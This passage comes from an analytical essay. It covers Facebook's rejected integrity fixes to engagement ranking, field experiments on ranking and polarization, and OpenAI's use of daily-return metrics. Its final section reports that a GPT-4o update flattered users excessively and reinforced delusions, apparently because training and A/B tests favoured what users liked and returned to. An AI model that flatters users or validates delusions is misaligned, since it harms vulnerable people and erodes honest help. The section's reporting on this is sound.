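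Haugen disagreed. "As soon as the election was over, they turned them back off," she said. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) ran an Associated Press story about an internal spreadsheet where staff had listed as many as 22 emergency measures that Facebook rolled back at some point after the election.

*We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) gives more of the dates. Dean Jackson helped write a memo, later leaked, for the House committee that investigated the Capitol riot. The memo describes 12 of the 63 emergency measures that Facebook used in the News Feed in 2020. One measure demoted posts containing keywords about voter fraud. Facebook ended it on 30 November, restored it after the riot on 6 January and ended it again at the end of that month. Facebook also withdrew many of its demotions of low-NEQ publishers after the election and briefly restored them after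 the riot. It kept the demotion of videos from those publishers throughout.

Facebook restored several measures within weeks of ending them, which weakens Clegg's account. These dates do not show that the measures would have prevented the riot, and Jackson does not claim that they would have.

Another measure in Jackson's article supports Clegg's point about bluntness. "Proportional demotion" reduced a post's distribution by a percentage equal to the system's confidence that the post was hate speech or incitement. If the system is 30 percent confident about each of 1,000 posts, and that confidence is accurate, about 700 of the posts break no rule but still lose 30 percent of their distribution. Facebook had to act on weak predictions like these to reach most of the harmful posts. Executives hesitated before agreeing to the measure, let it lapse in early December and brought it back after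 the riot.

Facebook seems to have weighed growth more directly in its decisions about groups. To limit the "Stop the Steal" movement, which claimed the election had been stolen, it stopped recommending groups less than 21 days old, and kept that rule. It withdrew other changes to groups after an internal study found what Jackson describes as a high trade-off between group growth and harm reduction.

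The company also had permanent ways of promoting better journalism. In January 2021 it began reducing the distribution of articles that contained no new reporting or analysis, according to *Prioritizing Original News Reporting on Facebook* (Brown and Levin, 2020), a company post with later updates. In December 2021 it stopped considering whether publishers were open about who wrote their articles, because that signal had not had a significant effect. Facebook was therefore willing to rank news permanently by whether it contained original reporting, but a lasting preference for trusted publishers had already failed in 2019.

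### "Eat Your Veggies", the policy review

*Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes an internal post from August 2019 about that attempt. Facebook had polled users about which news sources they trusted and planned to use the answers to favour "high quality" news. According to the post, the company decided not to reduce the flow of low-quality news, to avoid charges from "some quarters" of "perceived anti-conservative bias". In a document from August 2020, an employee wrote that a proposal to stop pushing highly partisan pages into people's feeds had ended similarly. The public relations department and the News Feed's own policy team had opposed it because they expected "certain political entities" to complain. Facebook has said that it never built and then withheld a News Feed change because of its potential effect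 on one political party. When Gizmodo asked how this fitted with the documents, a spokesperson declined to comment.

These objections carried weight because Facebook had a formal approval process. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) reports that every significant integrity change to the ranking needed approval from the public policy, legal, marketing and public relations departments, as well as from engineering managers. Staff called the process "Eat Your Veggies". When the departments could not agree, they presented their differing views to Zuckerberg.

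Lindsey Shepard, a former product-marketing director who helped set up the review, said it addressed a reasonable worry that overzealous engineers might let their politics influence the platform. Rosen gave a different reason in Facebook's May 2020 public reply to the article. He wrote that the company introduced the process, which vetted new products before release, because critics, including the media, said technology firms did too little to foresee misuse of their products. Either purpose would be a sensible reason for a review, but how often it blocked a fix depended on what reviewers treated as a fault.

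One fault they looked for was an uneven political effect. Integrity staff had found a larger network of accounts and publishers on the far right than on the far left in the United States, so even a rule against clickbait headlines reduced the reach of conservative posts more in total. If right-wing pages publish 60 of every 100 political clickbait posts and left-wing pages publish 40, a rule that halves each post's reach takes 30 posts' worth of reach from the right and 20 from the left, though it treats every post alike. Whether that is bias depends on whether one judges by equal treatment or by totals. Joel Kaplan, Facebook's policy chief and a former deputy chief of staff to President George W. Bush, was hard to persuade on this point, according to people who heard him discuss the proposals.

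Negative reviews by the policy team ended an attempt to build a classifier for hyperpolarized content. The wider review stopped a plan to suppress political clickbait more than other clickbait. Kaplan told Horwitz and Seetharaman that he and other executives had approved some changes to improve civic discussion. He said that when he blocked other changes, he was trying to bring "discipline, rigor and responsibility" to judging whether they worked and what unintended consequences they might have.

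### Sparing Sharing and Common Ground

In January 2017, Carlos Gomez Uribe, who had run Netflix's recommendation system, took over the integrity team for the News Feed. Within a few months he was pushing to reduce the influence of hyperactive users. Someone who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 posts had much more effect on what others saw than someone who engaged with 15. The most active accounts were also far more partisan on average. Some were active for up to 20 hours a day, which suggested that they were run by bots or by people working in shifts.

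Uribe's team proposed "Sparing Sharing", which would have reduced the spread of posts that these users disproportionately favoured. Posts popular on the far right and far left would have lost the most reach, and moderate users would have gained influence. Data scientists at Facebook believed it could also help against spam and against manipulation of the kind Russia had attempted in 2016.

Kaplan and other executives objected. According to people familiar with his comments, Kaplan asked what would happen to a Girl Scout troop whose members shared a lot to sell cookies. He later said he did not remember the example but had worried about publishers who happened to have enthusiastic followers. His concern has some merit, because there is nothing wrong with sharing a lot. But the proposal, as Horwitz and Seetharaman describe it, would have limited heavy sharers' extra influence, not how much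 they could share.

After hearing both sides in a short meeting, Zuckerberg told the staff to adopt the rule but cut its weighting by 80 percent. People briefed on the meeting said he also asked the staff not to bring him something like that again. Horwitz and Seetharaman report no test result for either version. If the full-strength rule had cut a post's chance of being seen by 50 percent, one-fifth strength would have cut it by 10 percent. A cut that small barely mattered in Narayanan's simulation, so the weakened rule may have had much less than one-fifth of the full rule's effect. Even the weakened rule may not have lasted, as the directory of leaked documents in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, includes one titled "Depreciating Sparing Sharing".

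Common Ground, a task force that Facebook's chief product officer Chris Cox championed, worked on polarization more directly in 2017 and 2018. Facebook already had reason for concern about its own recommendations. A 2016 presentation credited to the Facebook researcher Monica Lee reported that more than a third of large German political groups contained extremist content, and that 64 percent of all joins to extremist groups came from Facebook's recommendation tools.

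The task force saw the vilification of opponents as the problem, and did not try to change opinions or stop arguments. Its members noticed that some groups, often about hobbies, brought different kinds of people together constructively. One proposal would have let moderators move a fight about vaccines out of a parenting group and into a temporary subgroup, or limit how often members posted on the subject. Another would have recommended a wider range of groups than users would ordinarily come across. In a mid-2018 document, the team warned that its work might lower engagement. It called some of its proposals "antigrowth" and wrote that they would require Facebook to "take a moral stance".

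Kaplan argued that efforts to make conversations more civil were "paternalistic", according to people familiar with his comments. The team eventually disbanded. Horwitz and Seetharaman do not report any experiment that measured the loss of engagement, or a single decision that ended the project. The team's closure is weaker evidence of a trade-off than the word "antigrowth" might suggest, because that word described the team's prediction. Kaplan's objection was about whether Facebook should shape how people talk to each other at all. It seems to apply poorly to the subgroup idea, since a group's own moderators would have decided whether to use the feature.

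Rosen replied that the article had used "a couple of isolated initiatives we decided against" as evidence that Facebook didn't care. He listed measures that it had taken, such as tighter limits on which groups it recommended and lower distribution for groups that repeatedly broke its rules or shared false claims. He said some of these measures had reduced revenue. The Wall Street Journal accepted part of this complaint in a correction to its podcast about the article, *Facebook Officials Shut Down Attempts to Make it Less Divisive* (2020), acknowledging that an earlier version had wrongly described executives as having taken no steps on polarization. The article itself reported partial successes, including penalties for publishers that repeatedly shared false news and a preference for stories that appealed to more than one political camp.

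### "Correct the record" and hate bait

Roose and colleagues describe two further proposals from before the 2020 election. Facebook already notified people who had shared misinformation about Covid-19. One proposal, which staff called "correct the record", would also have told users that they had interacted with other kinds of false news and pointed them to an independent fact-check. Two people familiar with the discussions said that policy executives vetoed it because they feared that most of the notices would go to people who had shared false stories from right-wing websites. Rosen contradicted this account, saying that the tool had not been as effective as Facebook had hoped and that the company had decided to concentrate on other methods.

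Both explanations can be true, since executives can dislike a weak tool more when it is also politically awkward. Neither side published test results, so the dispute remains unresolved. The proposal also depended on third-party fact-checking, which Meta has since given up. House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2025) complained about that decision in a letter to the company.

The team used the term "hate bait" for posts that did not strictly break the hate speech rules but provoked a flood of hateful comments. Staff built an algorithm to find and demote these posts, and Facebook used it in groups but not on pages, where publishers post. The policy team had determined that on pages the algorithm would mainly affect right-wing publishers, according to two people with knowledge of the conversations. Rosen objected that it could punish publishers for what their followers wrote, and that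 someone could attack a page by filling it with toxic comments.

The risk of sabotage is a real design problem, because a rule that demotes a page for its comments gives the page's opponents a reason to write abusive ones. Publishers on either side could be victims. Facebook might have reduced the risk by discounting comments from accounts that had never visited the page, but Roose and colleagues do not say whether anyone tried this. Rosen denied that the company had shelved either project for political reasons or because it reduced usage. His denial about usage is easy to accept, since the employees had not blamed usage for these two decisions.

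### Departures

Uribe left Facebook within a year of proposing Sparing Sharing. He told Horwitz and Seetharaman that he was frustrated by executives' narrow focus on how integrity changes would affect American politics. He said his proposals did affect conservatives more in the United States, but the opposite was true in other countries.

In September 2018, managers told the News Feed staff that priorities were moving "away from societal good to individual value". If users regularly wanted to read hostile posts about groups they disliked, Facebook would not suppress the posts unless they broke a specific rule. Cox left several months later, though his disagreement with the company was about its move towards private encrypted messaging rather than safety. People involved said that he had lost most of his fights over integrity ranking and Common Ground, and that no senior executive took up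 the work after he left. Many of the more senior integrity staff also left the company or moved to Instagram.

Cox was back as chief product officer by November 2020, when he told staff he was proud of the labels Facebook had put on false claims about the election. In 2021, he and Pratiti Raychoudhury, the vice president of research, gave employees a document to help them answer the charge that Facebook divides people, according to BuzzFeed News. The document cited many academic studies but no recent data from the company's own research teams.

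In an internal survey in November 2020, about half of employees felt that Facebook had a positive effect on the world, down from roughly three-quarters earlier that year. The fall came during a year of arguments about President Trump's posts as well as about ranking, so it cannot be attributed to rejected fixes alone.

### Counting the reasons

The table leaves out the classifier for hyperpolarized content and the plan for political clickbait because the reviewers' specific reasons for stopping them are not public.

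| Fix | Test result or forecast | Who decided | Reason given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing downstream MSI beyond civic and health posts | Less false content in tests on civic and health posts | Zuckerberg | Possible cost to MSI | Not extended broadly; tests on political posts in 2021 |
| Demoting "bad for the world" posts | Less objectionable content, fewer sessions | The team, before approval | Fewer sessions | Weaker version launched |
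| Limits on groups after the 2020 election | High trade-off between group growth and harm reduction | Not reported | That trade-off (Jackson); return to normal conditions (Clegg) | Some withdrawn |
| Boost for quality news after the election | Mainstream news rose, hyperpartisan pages fell | Zuckerberg approved it | Always temporary | Withdrawn in December 2020 |
| Favouring trusted news, 2019 | Not reported | Not reported | Expected charges of anti-conservative bias | Dropped |
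| Sparing Sharing | Forecast of less influence for far right and far left | Zuckerberg | Unfair to enthusiastic followings (Kaplan); effect on US politics (Uribe) | Weight cut by 80% |
| "Correct the record" | Disputed | Policy executives | Uneven partisan effect (staff); limited effectiveness (Rosen) | Not extended beyond Covid-19 |
| Demoting hate bait | Forecast of most effect on right-wing pages | Policy team | Uneven partisan effect (staff); unfairness and sabotage (Rosen) | Groups only |
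| Demoting manufactured virality | Forecast of no loss in sessions or likes | Zuckerberg | Unclear integrity benefit | Set aside |
| Common Ground | Team's forecast of lower engagement | No single decision reported | "Paternalistic" (Kaplan) | Team disbanded |

According to staff and Jackson, Facebook rejected or limited three of the ten fixes to protect engagement or growth, four because of worries about how they would affect one political side, and one because of doubts about its effectiveness. Another expired as planned, and Common Ground has no single explanation. According to the company or its executives, the limits on groups also expired, "correct the record" was ineffective, and Sparing Sharing and the hate-bait rule were unfair to publishers. On that account, engagement explains two of the ten decisions and fear of bias accusations explains one, the 2019 trusted-news plan. The company's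 general denial would rule out that last explanation too.

Both counts include downstream MSI and the "bad for the world" test, which the staff who ran the work documented in writing. Both fixes survived in part, which suggests that a loss of engagement more often limited a fix than stopped it. But the ten cases reached the press through leaks, so they are not a random sample, and a team that expected to fail the launch rule may never have written its idea down.

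## What experiments show about engagement ranking and harm

Staff who proposed these fixes believed that engagement ranking was causing harm, and executives who limited the fixes often feared they would reduce usage. Experiments only partly support each belief. Ranking strongly affects what users see and how long they stay, but researchers have had more trouble showing that it changes what people think. In some tests of better-quality ranking, usage fell for a few weeks and then recovered.

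### Switching ranking off

In February 2018, a month after Zuckerberg announced the move to MSI, a Facebook researcher turned off almost all News Feed ranking for 0.05 percent of users. *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (Kantrowitz, 2021) describes the internal report on the test, which was among Haugen's documents. Users hid 50 percent more posts and saw twice as many from public pages they didn't follow, often because friends had commented there. MSI fell by 20 percent. The researcher had left on the first stage of ranking, which sorts posts for integrity before engagement, but wrote that "integrity bad metrics still shot through the roof".

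The unranked feed was worse by Facebook's own measures, which suggests that the algorithm isn't the whole problem. But the test doesn't show that the 2018 points were harmless, because it removed more than the rewards for comments and reshares. It also removed the demotion that normally pushes posts from those public pages far down the feed because users seem to complain about them.

Turning ranking off had mixed effects on the business. According to Kantrowitz, revenue rose because people scrolled longer in search of something interesting and saw more ads, but sessions were falling when the researcher wrote the report. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) argued that a company focused only on the bottom line would have kept ranking off, but conceded that annoyed users might eventually leave, reducing long-term revenue. A company that expected this would have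 had a commercial reason to keep ranking.

There is better evidence on how long the loss of usage lasts. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a one-day workshop of 18 people from industry and academia, along with the public evidence on each point they discussed. In 2018 Facebook gave some users a semi-chronological feed, and their time on the site was down 3 percent after ten days and still falling. Twitter has kept one group of users on a chronological feed since 2016, and years later they were seeing about 38 percent fewer posts a day. Several platforms told the workshop that usage stayed low for months or years in similar long-term groups.

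### The 2020 election experiments

The largest public tests took place around the 2020 US presidential election. Academics and Meta researchers changed the feeds of consenting users from 24 September to 23 December and surveyed them about politics. Under the terms set out in Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or feasibility reasons and could not censor the findings. The lead academics had the final say over the text.

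Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave one group a feed with the newest posts first (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*). The same team removed all reshared posts from another group's feeds (*Reshares on social media amplify political news*). Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) demoted everything from friends, groups and pages that a classifier judged to share the user's politics (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*).

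| Change to the feed | Participants | What users saw | Usage | Political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | About 23,000 on Facebook, 21,000 on Instagram | More political and untrustworthy content; less uncivil content on Facebook | Time down 20% on Facebook, 10% on Instagram | No significant change |
| No reshares | About 23,000 on Facebook | Less political news, including from untrustworthy sources | Fewer clicks and reactions | No detectable change, but less news knowledge |
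| Fewer like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | Like-minded share of views 36.2%, against 53.7% in the control group | No significant change in time spent | No measurable change on eight measures |

The time figures in the first row come from Cunningham and colleagues. They also report that the chronological feed raised the share of untrustworthy content by 70 percent on Facebook and 20 percent on Instagram.

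Among other attitudes, the surveys measured how much warmer people feel towards their own party than towards the other one (affective polarization). Nyhan and colleagues confidently ruled out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each of their eight main measures. An effect of that size would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Seven of the eight estimates were no larger than 0.03 standard deviations.

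The experiment that removed reshares is the closest public test of the 2019 proposal to limit deep reshares, though it went much further. It reduced exposure to untrustworthy news, as Facebook's staff would have predicted. It also left people knowing less about the news, because more of the reshared news came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. This supports Clegg's argument that some fixes have downsides. But the staff proposal would have slowed only posts far down a reshare chain, so users could still have learned the news from friends who shared it directly.

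Demoting like-minded sources came closer to improving integrity without reducing engagement. The share of views that went to uncivil content fell from 3.15 to 2.81 percent, and the share that went to sources that repeatedly posted misinformation fell from 0.76 to 0.55 percent. Users saw slightly fewer posts a day, 255 instead of 267, but the time they spent on Facebook did not change significantly.

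Meta welcomed the results. In Inquirer's *Facebook's algorithm not influencing beliefs, study finds*, Clegg says they add to research that has found "little evidence" of social media driving people apart in harmful ways or doing much to change their politics. That claim is much broader than three months of altered feeds can support. Suppose ranking raises polarization by 0.015 standard deviations every three months. Nyhan and colleagues could detect effects on affective polarization down to about 0.019, so they would probably miss it. Over ten years, the effect could add up to 0.6, which is large, or stay negligible if it faded after each quarter, as the effects of persuasion often do. The experiment can't distinguish between these cases, and Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure cumulative effects over years. They did find no evidence that the results differed with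 how long people had been on Facebook.

The design also leaves out the harm best supported by Facebook's own documents, that publishers and parties changed what they posted. If a Polish party started writing angrier posts in response to the 2018 ranking, both the treatment and control groups could see those posts, because giving one user a chronological feed doesn't change what the party writes. Cunningham and colleagues warn against reading null results as proof that platforms have no effect, since many publishers report that ranking affects them in ways that experiments on individual users don't capture.

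Facebook had also tested the 2018 change itself. It surveyed 100,000 people and found that general well-being, which was Zuckerberg's public reason for the change, did not differ between users who had the MSI ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. In another test from that year, MSI increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5 percent. Many users said in the summer surveys that their feeds had got worse, but feeds could have declined for everyone that year for other reasons. The satisfaction result is some evidence against blaming the whole decline on MSI.

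### Emergency measures in the control group

Facebook was running its break-glass measures during the last weeks of the election experiments. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the company had made 63 such changes to the News Feed, and that the paper on the chronological feed had not reported them. The ranked feed used as the control had therefore been adjusted to show less news from untrustworthy sources than usual.

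Using a separate Meta dataset of links, Bagchi and colleagues measured how often users viewed news from trustworthy and untrustworthy outlets over about a year. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, the untrustworthy share of news views was around 24 percent lower. In the chronological feed experiment, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 percent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, which is equivalent to the chronological feed's share being about 70 percent higher.

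A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that, in the same number of posts, the chronological feed showed 100 untrustworthy ones and the ranked feed showed 59. If the emergency measures had cut the ranked feed's number by 24 percent throughout the experiment, a normal ranked feed would have shown about 78. But the drop began some 40 days into the 91-day experiment, so about 68 is a better guess. Ordinary ranking would then have shown about a third less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of two-fifths less.

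The two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, so their figures don't combine exactly. Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news outlets, while the experiment counted any post from users with two or more reports against them. The 24 percent figure also comes from a comparison over time, not between random groups. False claims may have surged after the election, in which case the measures had a larger effect than the drop suggests.

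Guess and colleagues replied in *Science* (exchange summarized in Beckwith 2024, *Science publishes eLetter on 2023 study by Guess et al*). They accepted that the control condition had changed, but said this limited how far the results apply elsewhere and did not make them invalid. Their original paper had noted that its comparison was with the ranking Facebook used at the time. This seems a sound defence of the experiment, because users were randomly assigned to the two groups and the difference between the groups was real. It helps less in working out what Facebook's ranking did in 2019 or does now. The critique also adds some evidence for the integrity staff's case, since the share of untrustworthy news fell at the time Facebook changed its ranking to reduce it.

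Bagchi and colleagues add that academics must register their plans in advance, while platforms don't have to disclose major changes to their algorithms. A company that knew it was being studied could therefore improve its feed while the study ran. They don't claim that Facebook did this, and the threat of unrest after the election is enough to explain the measures.

### Experiments on X that moved attitudes

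Outside researchers have since found a way to run such experiments without a platform's help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, recruited 1,256 users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign. For ten days, a browser extension reordered each participant's feed, using a large language model to identify posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. Changing the prominence of these posts altered participants' affective polarization.

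The ten-day experiment on X thus changed how users felt about the opposing party, which the three-month experiment on Facebook had not done. The most likely reason is that Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts directly. Nyhan and colleagues demoted everything from like-minded sources, including family photos and recipes, which removed only about one uncivil post in nine. X users in 2024 may also have been easier to influence, or the effect might have faded within weeks of the experiment.

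A study in *Nature* by Ekaterina Zhuravskaya and colleagues suggests another explanation for the null results at Meta. It followed 4,965 active US users of X in 2023, and the effects of the algorithmic feed persisted after people returned to a chronological one, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*. The researchers suspect that first exposure to an algorithm has a lasting effect on what users do (PsyPost, *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*). If so, turning off the ranking for people who had used it for years, as Meta did in 2020, would have little effect even if turning it on had changed them.

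This explanation fits both sets of results, but nobody has tested it on Facebook. A shift towards conservatism is also not a harm as integrity teams used the word. For the Facebook case, the X experiments mainly show that ranking can change political attitudes under some conditions. They do not show that likes, comments and reshares had that effect at Facebook after 2018.

### Quality and usage over longer periods

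Switching ranking off is a crude way to reduce harm, and Facebook's staff had mostly proposed a milder change, adding other signals to the ranking. Some of these signals worked in short tests. When Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users would call them "worth your time", views of misinformation fell by 12 percent over 15 days, according to Cunningham and colleagues. In another internal analysis, a model that predicted which posts users would dislike reduced "viral inflammatory content" by 8 to 10 percent.

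Whether such changes reduce usage seems to depend on when companies measure it. Cunningham and colleagues write that companies typically use experiments of one to two weeks to decide what to launch, but judge a team's progress over six to twelve months by comparing users who get the new features with a holdout group that doesn't.

In a much longer comparison, called the "minimal integrity holdout", Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality rules in its ranking. The rules against clickbait and ad farms, which are sites that exist mainly to show advertising, made the most difference. After one month, the group with fewer rules was more active than other users by most measures and saw about 0.4 percent more posts. After two years, it was less active overall.

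YouTube saw a similar result over a shorter period. It lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in the holdout group. Haugen had told senators that a less toxic Facebook might earn more over five or ten years, and that nobody could test this. Facebook's two-year holdout is a partial test, and its results were in the direction she expected.

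A small change in how many users leave can explain the reversal. Take an invented integrity rule that reduces the number of posts each user sees by 0.4 percent. Without the rule, 2 percent of users leave each month. With it, 1.98 percent do, because a few find the site less irritating. After n months, total viewing with the rule, relative to viewing without it, is

0.996 × (0.9802 / 0.98)ⁿ

The result is below 1 for the first 19 months and above 1 from the 20th. In a one-month test with a million users in each group, about 20,000 would leave from one group and 19,800 from the other. Chance often produces a gap that large, so an analyst would see a clear loss of viewing but could not detect the gain in retention that later outweighs it.

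Facebook may have tested some of the fixes it limited too briefly. The trial of changes to reshare chains in at-risk countries was due to last one month, the point at which the group with fewer quality rules was still ahead. The "bad for the world" team weakened its model after early tests showed a fall in sessions. That fall might have lasted, but Roose and colleagues do not report a longer test, so the trade-off that shaped the final version may partly reflect measuring too soon. A chatbot company that compares two versions over two weeks could make the same mistake.

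Facebook also ran an experiment on notifications, though it concerned annoyance more than harm. *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog by the company's data scientists, reports that some users received only a few, highly relevant notifications. Usage fell at first, and a team working to the usual timetable would probably have ended the experiment then. The data scientists suspected that satisfied users would come back more, so they kept it going for a year. Usage slowly recovered, and by the end these users were on Facebook more than those who received the normal number of notifications.

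Meta has since reported cutting notifications on Instagram as well. Meta (2022) reports that engagement did not decline when it sent fewer notifications and limited them to people whose behaviour they would change. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a system that demotes repetitive notifications. Daily volume fell significantly, and users clicked on a larger share of those they received. Removing notifications that people ignore raises the click rate even if nobody clicks more often, so the larger share is weaker evidence than it looks. All three accounts come from Meta, which has little reason to publish experiments where usage never recovered.

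People in long-term chronological-feed groups at Twitter and elsewhere, who lost engagement ranking altogether, kept using the product less. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as strong evidence that engagement ranking increases retention, and argue that adding quality signals can increase it further. Their evidence for the second claim is weaker and includes the belief of most workshop participants. They know of no clear public evidence that ranking based on surveys of individual posts increases retention.

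The long-term effect on usage also depends on what kind of content is removed. Clickbait disappoints the people who click on it, so they plausibly leave sooner when they see more of it. Someone who enjoys rumours about discarded ballots may not tire of them, and the harm falls partly on other people. A two-year test might then show that usage stays lower after the rumours are removed, and the company would still face a trade-off between integrity and engagement. Facebook's holdout can't settle this, since most of its effect came from clickbait and ad farms.

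More companies could find out by running longer tests. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) proposes that platforms keep holdout groups for at least 12 months, publish the combined results and let an independent party audit them. It also recommends that companies disclose the metrics they use to judge product teams, because teams are rewarded for short-term gains in usage. Four members of the expert group behind it also worked on the Cunningham paper, so the two papers do not support the idea independently.

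Companies can't run a long holdout for every possible set of weights, because each one needs many users and a lot of time. They also have to withhold an improvement from some people to measure its effect. For two years, the users in Facebook's holdout had less protection from clickbait and ad farms than everyone else.

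## ChatGPT and the daily return metric, 2023 to 2026

In early 2023, a few months after it released ChatGPT, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company, which it later bought, to track how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, said the decision was controversial at the time in an interview for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), a New York Times investigation. OpenAI's researchers had judged their work by whether a new demonstration impressed people, and Turley recalls them asking why it mattered whether anyone used the chatbot.

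The reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with the company's approval and some anonymously. Turley spoke on the record about 2023, but much of what is known about the decisions of 2025 comes from people the reporters do not name.

Turley's colleagues were objecting to a commercial idea of success, but other staff had already worried about harm to users. In 2020 Replika, an app where people create a chatbot friend, was paying to use OpenAI's language model, and many of its users fell in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicide and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Some colleagues shared her concern, but others thought adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers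 from using its tools for adult content. Krueger later said that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI gave up fairly little by parting with Replika, since the usage it lost belonged to a customer.

### Return rates and the April 2025 update

By April 2025 the share of people who came back to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokeswoman, told the Times that the company tracks whether users return because that shows the product is useful enough to come back to. This is often true, since someone who gets a good answer about a tax form will probably ask about the next one. But someone who returns every night because the chatbot agrees that he has discovered a secret of the universe raises the figure by the same amount. A study that OpenAI ran with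 MIT had found the worst social and mental outcomes among the heaviest users.

OpenAI judged the failed update to GPT-4o, then the default model, by this metric. In the A/B test, users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH prolonged conversations and praised users too much, according to one of its members. OpenAI released HH on Friday 25 April and decided that Sunday to withdraw it. OpenAI has confirmed that testers had doubts, but the claim that HH increased daily returns comes from the unnamed employees.

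Withdrawing HH did not end the problem. OpenAI went back to GG, the version from late March, which was one of the updates that Altman, its chief executive, had called too sycophantic. The company kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than the version before it. OpenAI accepted some flattery to keep those capabilities, and usage may not have been a factor.

OpenAI traced the fault in HH to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in a Wall Street Journal article, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, that the method had a longer history. According to passages reproduced by the blogger ziyunli, ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Staff called this LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early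 versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but users liked the model, so engineers kept relying on the signals for later updates. Some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. The Journal's sources for the name and description were again unnamed people involved in the training.

If this account is right, usage could influence ChatGPT twice, first through training on what users preferred and then through an A/B test that favoured the version they returned to. The test would not reveal a bias from the training, since the same users' tastes influenced both.

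### GPT-5 and the Code Orange

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, and psychiatrists at a Stanford University lab compared the two models that October. Nina Vasan, who directs the lab, said GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the person's condition. It still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

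OpenAI had also begun to measure the problem. Its safety team analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Among 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The estimates include people who showed signs for any reason, so they do not measure how many ChatGPT had made worse.

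A large enough A/B test could have detected signs this common. Suppose two groups have a million users each, and about 700 people in the first show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the second group used a more flattering version that raised the number by a fifth, it would have about 840. That gap is more than three times the size of a typical chance difference. With 100,000 users in each group, the gap would be 14 people, which chance could easily explain. In April, though, OpenAI could not have run this comparison at any size, because its investigators were not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. They were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation.

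Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. Altman told reporters at a dinner, "I think we totally screwed up some things on the rollout", according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Concedes GPT-5 Was a Misfire, Bets on GPT-6*, a summary of a report in The Verge. By mid-October he wrote that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could therefore relax its restrictions. Customers could now choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". Altman also planned to let adults have erotic conversations, which would reverse the rule from the Replika years. OpenAI announced this plan before hearing from its new council of outside experts, which it said would consider how erotica might affect users' well-being.

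That same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new model wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees with access to the company's Slack. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not name the four employees or quote the memo at length, and they report no denial from OpenAI.

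A growth target is ordinary in a consumer business, and OpenAI could have met this one by making ChatGPT faster or more accurate. It was also modest compared with the company's goal of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, which would have required a rise of about 25 percent from 800 million. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's report of that goal, which the Journal's sources, also unnamed, said the company missed. The Code Orange is relevant because of the diagnosis attached to the target. If the trouble with a safer model is that people don't connect with it, the most direct remedy is to make it warmer, and warmth was what had gone wrong in the spring.

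The reporters don't claim that the Code Orange led to the new personalities, and the order of events within October is unclear. Letting users choose a personality also differs from making every user's chatbot flatter them by default, because people who want a blunt assistant can have one. But the people most at risk may be the most likely to pick the friendly version. OpenAI could have checked this by comparing signs of distress across the personalities, though Hill and Valentino-DeVries report no such comparison.

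### The "code red" of December 2025

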